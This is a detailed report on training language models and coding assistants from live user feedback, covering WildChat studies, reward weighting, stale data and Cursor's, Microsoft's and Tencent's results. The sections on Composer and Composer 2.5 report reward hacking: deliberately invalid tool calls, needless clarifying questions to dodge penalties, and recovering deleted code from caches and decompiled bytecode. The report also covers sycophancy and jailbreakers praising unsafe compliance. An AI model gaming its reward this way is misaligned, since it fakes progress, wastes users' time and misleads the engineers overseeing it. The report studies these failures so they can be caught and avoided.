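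The preferred answer in each pair is a guess, because the user never saw it. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs by having GPT-4 compare the two answers with the user's preference in view, and it chose the preferred answer in over 70% of cases. Without the preference in view, GPT-4 often chose answers written with no knowledge of what the user wanted. This is a good reason to consult users, but the first result also means that more than a fifth of the pairs may be useless or misleading for training.

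In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) kept the original answers and graded each one by the user's reply, using five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. In a first sample of 10,000 replies, 82% expressed no verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more approval, they counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. This risks grading incomplete answers too highly, because people also ask follow-up questions when the first answer left something out.

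The labelling model chose "neutral" whenever the evidence was weak. Two rounds of cleaning followed. The first changed a neutral reply to positive if it closely resembled a positive reply from the same user within two turns, which added about 12,310 examples. The second looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal. It corrected only about 572 labels in a final set of 186,000, but leaving out those corrections lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy from 90.4% to 28.5% on tests where refusing was right. It also raised accuracy from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where the model should help. The cleaning was worthwhile on balance, but part of the improvement on justified refusals came from favouring unjustified ones too.

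After dropping the neutral replies, Peng and colleagues numbered the other levels from 1 to 4 and trained the reward model on three yes-or-no questions, each with a cross-entropy loss: is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3? The final score is

R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. The training does not assume that the grades are evenly spaced. The final score does, since each step up adds one point whether it is the step from rejection to correction or from engagement to thanks.

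Both methods attach one verdict to a whole reply, although users often say several things at once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide replies into parts. A factual correction applies to any valid answer, so it changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy suits only some occasions, so it trains a separate component that determines when such refinements apply. A request for an unrelated poem isn't used for training. A single score would not separate these parts, and the model might start using kitchen analogies in every explanation.

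### Combining several rewards

Developers seldom train on user feedback alone. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ · R_helpful + w₂ · R_safe + w₃ · R_user

Each R is the score from one reward model, and each w is a weight that the developer sets. Meta weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in every version, and weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version.

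Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.6, and they are equally safe. Leaving out safety and weighting helpfulness at 0.7, a heart weight of 0.1 gives the candid answer 0.59 and the flattering one 0.55. A heart weight of 0.3 gives them 0.65 and 0.67. The flattering answer scores higher once the heart weight exceeds about 0.23, even though the answers, users and reward models are unchanged. The feedback doesn't show whether the weight should be above or below that threshold.

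The scale of each reward matters as much as its weight. If the developer first corrected the heart scores for rebalancing, the scores of 0.3 and 0.6 would become about 0.4% and 1.3%, and the candid answer would win easily even at a weight of 0.3. How the developer samples rare clicks can therefore change how much those clicks count, even if the weight stays the same.

Adding a reward also dilutes the existing ones. When a reward for hearts is added with a weight of 0.3, helpfulness keeps its weight of 0.7 but falls from 70% of the total weight to 54%. OpenAI similarly explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update by saying that the added thumbs data and other changes had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

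Meta had each reward model score answers to its own set of prompts instead of adding the models' scores together. The heart model scored answers to ordinary users' prompts, and the safety model scored answers to deliberately provocative ones. The three tasks were competing influences on the same model. The safety model did not score the same answers as the heart model, so it could not directly offset the heart model's tendency to give lower scores to valid refusals, which users rarely reward. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the heart model's training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Peng and colleagues tried to correct the same bias in the labels.

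### Release, repeat, and the trouble with old ratings

Before release, developers run the new model through automated tests. OpenAI also has staff try it by hand and checks it for safety before a small A/B test. Once the model is live, users start rating its answers, and the company has to decide how long ratings of the previous model remain useful.

The standard theory of RL gives a strict answer. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which computes the change in the model's parameters that would raise the average reward fastest:

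∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

θ stands for the parameters and J(θ) for the average reward. s is the situation, here the state of the developer's code, and a is the action, here a suggestion or the decision to show none. R(s, a) is the reward, ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, and E is an average over situations and over the actions the current model takes in them. In practice, the training program makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. As Jain stresses, the equation holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. Data of this sort is called on-policy. After a single update the model has changed, and the existing data describes a predecessor.

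Suppose users of a long-winded chatbot prefer its shorter answers. Training on their ratings improves the next version by making it more concise. If the company trains on the same ratings again, it still rewards brevity, because the users were all rating the old model. The answers shrink until they leave out things people need, and the data contains no low ratings for answers that short because nobody had seen one yet. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Old ratings also contain no information about mistakes that only the new model makes.

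One way to keep the data fresh is to update the model quickly. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and gather the data for the next step, and about five hours to complete a cycle for Composer. Another way is to have a second model play the user, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeated KTO in rounds, each time using simulated users' judgments of the latest model. Simulation can supply fresh data at any time, but the model then learns to satisfy the simulator.

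Other methods use only logs. In a second version of their dataset, Shi and colleagues had the model being trained write both answers in each pair, one with the user's preference in view and one without. Smaller models followed the preferences only about half the time, so the researchers discarded the failures and kept between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs per model. Qwen 2 learned more from its own pairs than from GPT-4's, while Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 learned more from GPT-4's. On-policy data evidently has an advantage, but better answers can outweigh it. Even these pairs are only partly on-policy, because the complaints behind them were about ChatGPT.

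Li and colleagues train on logged answers that a different model may have written. They add a term to the loss that pulls the new model towards its original behaviour wherever the correction gives no reason to change. Like the KL penalty, this term limits the damage from stale data, but neither provides information about what users would think of an answer they have not seen.

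## Do models improve when they are trained on logs of real conversations?

Training on recorded conversations usually raises a model's scores on tests in which another AI model judges open-ended answers. Much of that rise remains when researchers repeat the training without the users' feedback. There is little evidence that real users' chats teach a model to solve problems it previously got wrong.

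In August 2022 Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3, hoping that conversations with the public would help to improve it. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) calls this continual learning, but the researchers planned to retrain the model on successive large batches of data rather than update it during conversations. They also recognised that the method would have to withstand hostile users. Meta then fine-tuned the model on the data it had gathered to produce BlenderBot 3x. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that BlenderBot 3x did better than the original in human evaluations. Conversations with both versions still showed problems, and the researchers noted that people find it harder to give useful feedback as models become more capable than they are.

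Most messages from BlenderBot users contained no rating, so Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, judged the chatbot's messages by the length and sentiment of the user's reply and by the user's reaction. Human evaluators found the models trained on these signals better than the baseline. However, training for longer conversations could make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, presumably because people write back when provoked. Training for positive sentiment or reactions could reduce this behaviour.

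### Style, fit and ability

A better score can reflect better style, a better fit to the user's request, or a new ability. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary of a contract. Making the summary more readable improves its style, and keeping it to 100 words improves its fit to the request. If the model used to misread the termination clause and now reads it correctly, it has gained an ability.

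The usual tests only partly separate these gains. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses a similar method on 500 harder, mostly technical requests. Scores on both tests mix style with fit, and may also reflect correctness. IFEval separates fit from style better, because a program checks whether each answer follows instructions such as a word limit. Tests of mathematics and factual knowledge provide the best evidence of ability because their questions have known answers.

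### How much the feedback adds

Three projects trained small open models with feedback from the WildChat conversations. Each also ran a comparison that shows roughly what the users contributed.

Shi and colleagues trained Phi 3, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2 on their 20,281 pairs of answers, first by imitating the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they had GPT-4 write two answers to each of 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard training collection, and choose the better answer. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in both sets, but only the first set reflected users' complaints.

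Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts from another collection. Llama generated eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with ArmoRM, a reward model built from conventional preference data.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two training methods on the same Llama model. In the first, the model rewrote an answer in response to the user's complaint, and DPO trained it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model chose the best and worst using a summary of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations. For comparison, the researchers also ran the first method without the complaint and the second without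 the summary. They evaluated the results on standard tests and on the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. For those conversations, OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original, taking the user's earlier conversations into account.

All figures in the table are win rates in per cent, except the Arena-Hard score, which works in much the same way.

| Source and model | Test | Before training | Trained without user feedback | Trained with it |
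|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Phi 3 | AlpacaEval | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Shi and colleagues, LLaMA 3 | AlpacaEval | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen 2 | AlpacaEval | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | AlpacaEval | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Jin and colleagues, complaints | AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
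| Jin and colleagues, complaints | WildChat users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, user summaries | AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 77.0 | 77.9 |

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Phi 3 gained 10.6 points on AlpacaEval when trained on user data and 8.2 points when trained on data that involved no users. Qwen 2 did slightly better without user data. The two training sets also used different prompts, so even the small differences in favour of feedback are not purely due to it. When each model wrote its own training answers, all three models scored higher with user data, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Peng and colleagues have the strongest result on general tests, because feedback accounts for most of their gain on Arena-Hard.

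User feedback seems mainly to improve how well responses fit what the user wanted, because its advantage tends to be larger when the judge knows what that was. In Jin and colleagues' test on WildChat users, using the complaints added 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 on AlpacaEval. Using the user summaries added 8.3 points on a separate measure of personal fit and almost nothing on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with 540 held-out requests from users who had been dissatisfied. Their LLaMA 3 model beat the UltraFeedback version 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. When the judge could also read the users' preferences, it won 50.8% of the time.

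Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, which are imperfect. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 57% of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, although the experts agreed with one another on only 63%. In a human evaluation by Jin and colleagues, ten people preferred the two trained models' answers to the original Llama's 73% and 74% of the time. But they did not compare the trained models with the versions trained without feedback, so this result shows that the training worked but not how much the users contributed.

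Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite prompted by a user's complaint if an existing reward model scored it below the original answer, and they filtered the rest for quality. Training on complaints added 23.4 points on the WildChat test and 17.7 on the standard tests with these filters, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. Much of the improvement therefore depended on filtering the changes that users' remarks suggested.

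Having more users also helped. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 people than from ten people who supplied the same amount of data. Peng and colleagues' reward model likewise improved when they drew a dataset of fixed size from ten times as many users. User logs therefore have an advantage over paid annotation, where a few dozen people may supply all the judgements.

### Why the logs are noisy

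Liu, Zhang and Choi gave the most careful negative account in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the latter collected largely from people using a website to test and compare chatbots. They first labelled 109 conversations by hand. More than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations were feedback, and almost all the feedback was negative.

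They then examined 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each collection. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Users tended to praise a model for complying with an improper request, and in LMSYS many of them were using praise to encourage the model to break its safety rules. A developer who rewards answers that earn thanks would therefore reward some of this compliance. Most complaints, by contrast, were about poor answers rather than refusals, since refusals made up under 3% of answers in every group and were no more common among answers that drew complaints.

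Some of the noise came from the labelling. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to find feedback on a large scale, caught only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. It did much better on short extracts chosen because they contained feedback. Better labelling could remove some of the noise without users changing their behaviour.

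The training experiment tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for three sets of 20,000 conversations. The first set was chosen at random, and the second contained conversations in which someone had complained. The third contained the same conversations as the second, but this time GPT-4o-mini was shown the complaints. The researchers trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, then tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are about five times as long.

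| Logs and model | MT-Bench: random | MT-Bench: complaint hidden | MT-Bench: complaint shown | WildBench: random | WildBench: complaint hidden | WildBench: complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |

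Showing the complaint to GPT-4o-mini raised MT-Bench scores in three of the four cases and lowered WildBench scores in all four. Vicuna had scored 26.0 on WildBench before any of this training, and it scored lower after the training that used complaints.

Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest an explanation. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label. The new answer includes the label, and the small model trained on it learns to add things that nobody requested. This helps when requests are short and vague, as on MT-Bench, but WildBench requests are long and explicit, and a model that guesses at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a complaint can show very well what one user wants now but still be a poor guide to what the next user will want.

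Training only on users' approval and disapproval, with KTO, could also make a model worse. Vicuna's WildBench score fell to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS logs and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral, a small model, improved from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat, but it improved far more, to 56.2, when it was trained to imitate a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, on random prompts.

### Giving different feedback different updates

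The selective method Li and colleagues published in August 2026 addresses this problem of scope. It trains one module on necessary corrections and another on optional refinements, and discards the parts of a reply that hold no clear lesson. The refinement module takes the model's default answer and either leaves it unchanged or requests a small revision.

When Li and colleagues applied this to 15,000 real exchanges from Peng and colleagues' WildChat data, the model Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as necessary corrections, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as unusable. Optional refinements were more than twice as common as necessary corrections, which fits the explanation that Liu, Zhang and Choi proposed.

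Three ordinary methods lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score on the same data, from 82.6% to 81.8% with imitation, 82.0% with DPO and 79.8% with self-distillation, which trains a model to answer as if it had already read the user's reply. Selective training raised the score to 86.4%, and also raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 44.5% to 47.7%. A second model, Ministral3-14B, showed the same pattern. The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of selective training, because Li and colleagues used a learning rate 25 times as high for imitation and DPO. This does not apply to self-distillation, which had a lower rate and scored worst.

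Separating necessary corrections from optional refinements accounted for part of the gain. When the researchers sent both through a single module, Ministral's IFEval score was 67.6%, compared with 65.9% originally and 69.7% with the full method.

Selective training only partly answers the noise objection. It limits the spread of personal preferences and deals well with jailbreakers' praise, because the model learns nothing from a reaction that requests no change. But sorting cannot supply information that a user left out, and an AI annotator found that only 50% of the real exchanges contained feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97% of exchanges with simulated users. The model being trained also does the sorting, so the sorting is least reliable when the user has information the model lacks. The sorting rules check whether a remark fits the request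 but not whether the request is acceptable, so a user's objection to a justified refusal could be treated as a necessary correction. Li and colleagues did not design any of their tests to look for this.

### Tasks with checkable answers

The evidence for new ability is much weaker. Peng and colleagues raised Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.6% to 87.9%, but training with the conventional reward model raised it to 86.7%. On the harder MATH-500, the score rose by two points, or ten problems, which could easily be chance. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training with the conventional reward model produced a higher score than their method, 50.3% against 48.9%. Li and colleagues' selective training left MMLU-Pro scores practically unchanged, while the ordinary methods lowered them.

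Peng and colleagues did find one contrary result. Their reward model was better than much larger conventional ones at preferring correct answers over polished but wrong ones. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of a test called RM-Bench, where the best competitor scored 62.8%. Users in WildChat often complained about long answers that were wrong, so their feedback contained some information about correctness. That information helped the reward model rank answers, but a chatbot trained with it improved only slightly.

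Jin and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 26.5% to 31.8% on average across four reasoning tests, but they used simulated users instead of real ones. They started with 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had already marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated users pointed to the faulty step with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model then rewrote its solution and was trained to prefer the rewrite. This shows that reliably pointing out a mistake is useful even without giving the right answer. However, a student who has asked a chatbot for help with the same problem often cannot tell which step is wrong.

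Programmers are in a better position because they usually have to finish the job themselves. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Echo* to train a code-completion model for Tencent's assistant CodeBuddy. Their system recorded the code before and after the cursor, waited until the programmer had moved on, and then recorded the code that was now between them. A language model trimmed this to the part that would have been useful as a suggestion, and other checks removed errors, passwords and malicious code. They then trained the 6.7-billion-parameter completion model to imitate 50,000 of the resulting examples.

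Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement extended to outside users, whose code was not among the training examples. They accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a version trained on conventional data.

It is harder to say how much of this was new ability. Dong and colleagues gave little weight to standard programming tests, which they consider remote from everyday work, so their main results measure how often programmers accepted suggestions, not whether the code was correct. The model also learned to keep its suggestions short enough to check in seconds and to make none when the programmer needed none, both of which could raise acceptance without better programming. Among Tencent's developers, the model's share of the code written rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%, a much smaller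 relative increase than in acceptance. The rise shows that the model did not merely suggest less, but its small size suggests that shorter and better-timed suggestions account for part of the gain in acceptance. As Dong and colleagues acknowledge, the code a programmer leaves behind may also be a quick workaround, which the model would learn to imitate.

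## Has training on live use made coding assistants better?

Training on live use has improved coding assistants, but mostly by small amounts. Coding products provide the clearest published evidence, because a developer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds and the editor can check later whether the code is still there. Much of this evidence comes from Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). In live training, Cursor serves a model to users, trains it on their reactions and redeploys it within hours.

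### Fewer suggestions from Tab

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Under Jain's simplified reward, Tab should show a suggestion only when the developer is more than 25% likely to accept it. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether Tab can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

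That 25% threshold is fairly demanding. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), developers accept about 30% of the completions they see in JetBrains's code editors, and in 2022 they accepted 27.5% of GitHub Copilot's. Since these averages are close to the threshold, many individual suggestions probably fall below it.

A company can also remove weak suggestions with a separate filter. Jain describes one that GitHub Copilot used in 2022, a small statistical model with 11 input features, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the model's score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold weak suggestions, so that the decision could draw on what Tab had learned about code.

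The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If developers used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, with about 30% fewer rejected suggestions if the old acceptance rate was around 30%, as at JetBrains.

Tab may also have become somewhat better at predicting edits. A perfect filter, removing only suggestions that developers would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate by 27% (1 / 0.79 ≈ 1.27). Tab's rate rose slightly more than that, and real filters make mistakes, so some of its suggestions were probably better than the old ones, though perhaps only because they were shorter or easier to check, as with Tencent's completion model. Jain also compares two finished models, so any other difference between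 them would contribute to the result.

### Updating an agent every five hours

Tab makes one suggestion and gets one reaction. Composer, Cursor's agent, may take dozens of steps before the developer responds, so a single reaction has to count as feedback on all of them.

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These can closely reproduce a user's computer, but not the behavior of users, who give vague instructions and change their minds. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how live training avoids this problem. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. The rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs very large batches. An update can still make the model worse in unexpected ways, so before releasing each one, Cursor runs automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for any significant decline.

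Cursor measured the effect of training Composer 1.5 on live use with an A/B test among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Composer's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the time users spend waiting) fell by 10.3%.

If these are relative changes, users who used to send 100 dissatisfied messages now send about 97. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how many training cycles produced the gains. If the gains took a few days, they could add up to a lot over a year. If they took months, live training would look more like a way of making small improvements to a finished model. The largest change was in speed, which developers value, but a faster agent cannot necessarily solve harder problems.

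### Two ways around the reward

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, both of which relied on actions that the reward did not penalise.

Composer learned to avoid negative rewards in two ways. It made deliberately invalid tool calls, which went unpenalised until the engineers began counting them as failures. It also asked needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking the developer a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward has to make editing the better choice once the request is clear enough. Tab's reward has a threshold of this kind, since making a suggestion scores higher than holding back once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold because of a quirk that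 Jackson and colleagues do not specify, so training kept favouring questions and Composer edited less and less code. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks harder to get away with. It increases the risk because the model can exploit any flaw in the way Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. Hacks are harder to get away with because real users need working code and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. This is true, but Composer's two hacks were possible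 because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Those hacks only weakly support the argument. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints from users. In the case of invalid calls, the engineers were discarding examples in which users had good reason to be annoyed, so that annoyance could not correct the model.

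Engineers also catch reward hacking in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these workarounds using AI agents as monitoring tools. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives two milder examples from the previous model, which at times wrote long chains of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers noticed these habits during training and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

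Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* contains a better argument for training with real users. It is an interview with Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure. Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and will then try tricks to get a better reward. Live training removes this difference between training and use, but the model can still exploit flaws in the live system.

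Evidence from GitHub Copilot counts against relying on users to expose faults. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a model that sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, if a developer added a password field after the email field on a form, the model might suggest putting it before the email field elsewhere. The model repeated such errors across several edits in one response. A/B tests with users showed no significant decline in any of the measures Microsoft used to guard against harm, and existing benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. Microsoft's staff found it by using the model themselves. Users presumably rejected much of the misplaced code, but their rejections were too few to stand out in the averages.

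### Using clicks to check an automated judge

Microsoft uses a language model's judgments to set Copilot's reward, rather than using acceptances and dismissals directly. Its researchers chose this method after finding that simple rules based on recorded outcomes admitted weak edits to the training data and excluded useful ones. The model judged each suggestion on 14 criteria, including whether the edit was correct, necessary and in line with what the developer was doing. A suggestion that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. Ordinary programs also rejected suggestions that had the wrong format or made working code fail to compile.

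The researchers calibrated the judge by comparing its verdicts with records of suggestions that developers had accepted or rejected. An AI agent then rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer good suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer bad ones. The researchers measured these improvements on the same examples they had used to adjust the instructions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. Still, a careless click has less influence this way than it would as a direct reward, because the judge has to base its verdict on something in the code.

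The project's main aim was to replace three separate models with one without making Copilot worse, and it largely succeeded. The model from the first stage of training displayed suggestions 6.8% sooner, with no significant change in how many suggestions developers accepted. After the second stage, which also included changes to the editor, users dismissed 10.1% fewer suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The amount of accepted code that users kept fell slightly, but not significantly. Since a 10% difference was not significant in this trial, Cursor's differences of 2% and 3% are hard to interpret without margins of error, although Cursor may have tested them on far more people.

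A simple change to the editor had a larger effect than the training. The editor used to show some suggestions again, in a different form, after the developer had ignored them. When Microsoft stopped this without changing the model, dismissals fell by 22.4%. Dismissal and acceptance rates therefore measure the whole product, so a company can improve them without improving its model.

GitHub also reported meaningful improvements from training on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot, including higher acceptance rates in several languages, when it announced its new terms for customers' data. It gave no figures and described no comparison. The claim is plausible, because Tencent obtained a similar result with its own developers and found that the improvement extended to outside users. But interaction data includes the surrounding code and the developer's instructions as well as the decision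 to accept or reject a suggestion, so the model may have improved mainly from seeing more professional code rather than from the employees' decisions.

### Cursor's data in Grok

Grok 4.5's training used Cursor's data on a much larger scale. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model together, and SpaceXAI launched it on 8 July 2026, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering both existing software and developers' exchanges with coding agents. For comparison, Anthropic pretrained Claude Opus 5 on text containing more than ten trillion tokens.

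Grok 4.5 probably learned from most of this data by predicting the next token. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that much Cursor data had gone into "supplementary training" for V9-Medium, a Grok foundation model, before fine-tuning and RL. If Grok 4.5 was trained in the same order, it mostly learned from the data how developers and agents work. The logs can still contain feedback. If a developer writes "that broke the login page" and the agent then repairs it, the model learns to predict the repair as well as the mistake. But next-token prediction does not penalize the mistake, as a negative reward would.

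SpaceXAI and Cursor changed several other things at the same time. SpaceXAI told CNA that it had used tens of thousands of Nvidia processors and had filtered the data carefully. Cursor also used RL on difficult problems. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the training environments. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers several months to build. The launch results for Grok 4.5 cannot show how much each change contributed.

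They also exclude CursorBench, because Cursor had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data. Cursor builds the benchmark from its engineers' real coding sessions, so the model may have seen some of the code used in the tasks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* had described this way of building the benchmark as a safeguard because the tasks did not appear in public code, but that did not help when Cursor trained on its own code. Cursor acknowledged that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on the test, could not say how large it was, and removed the data for future models. A company that trains on its users' projects and builds tests from similar projects has to keep the two separate, or its scores will partly reflect what the model has memorized.

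Cursor and SpaceXAI have put less emphasis on user data in describing the models that followed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, the model had a longer supplementary training run, with model-generated data on reasoning and technical subjects and "high-quality engineering data". Grok 4.5 rewrote the example solutions for fine-tuning, and automated checks removed the faulty ones. Grok 4.7 had a larger base and a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. It scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 40.4% for Grok 4.6. In November 2026, Grok 4.8 was still in RL, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. None of these accounts mentions users' ratings or reactions, but this is only weak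 evidence that user data has become less important, because the engineering data may well include Cursor logs.

### How much of the progress is due to users?

Composer's history allows a rough comparison between live training and other methods. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to use. Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used RL on simulated tasks. The table gives the scores Cursor measured, in per cent.

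| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes no role for live feedback in the training behind that gain. The 25 points cannot be compared directly with the 2.28% from live training, because one is a difference in benchmark scores and the other is based on the rate of kept edits. The improvement was also largest on CursorBench, which is Cursor's own test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairing software, Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Still, Composer 2 improved substantially on two of the three tests, and the published gains from live training are modest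 by comparison.

Cassano and Dzhulgakov gave a similar assessment. Cassano called live RL "pretty inefficient" and said it cannot create a good model from scratch, because people will not use a bad model and so will not provide feedback. Cursor therefore first trains its models in simulation to reason and use tools. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", though Cassano hoped it would one day contribute much more.

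One reason for the inefficiency is that a simulation can repeat a task. Suppose Composer tries the same task 16 times and succeeds 12 times. The average reward is 0.75, so a success is 0.25 better than average and a failure 0.75 worse. If it succeeds only twice, the average is 0.125 and a success is 0.875 better, so training reinforces it much more strongly. This comparison separates the quality of an attempt from the difficulty of the task. A real developer asks once and sees one attempt, so if the developer is dissatisfied, Cursor can't tell whether Composer made an unusual mistake or the task was beyond it. Cursor also has less freedom to let a live model experiment, because a failed attempt wastes a customer's time, whereas in a simulation it uses only computing time.

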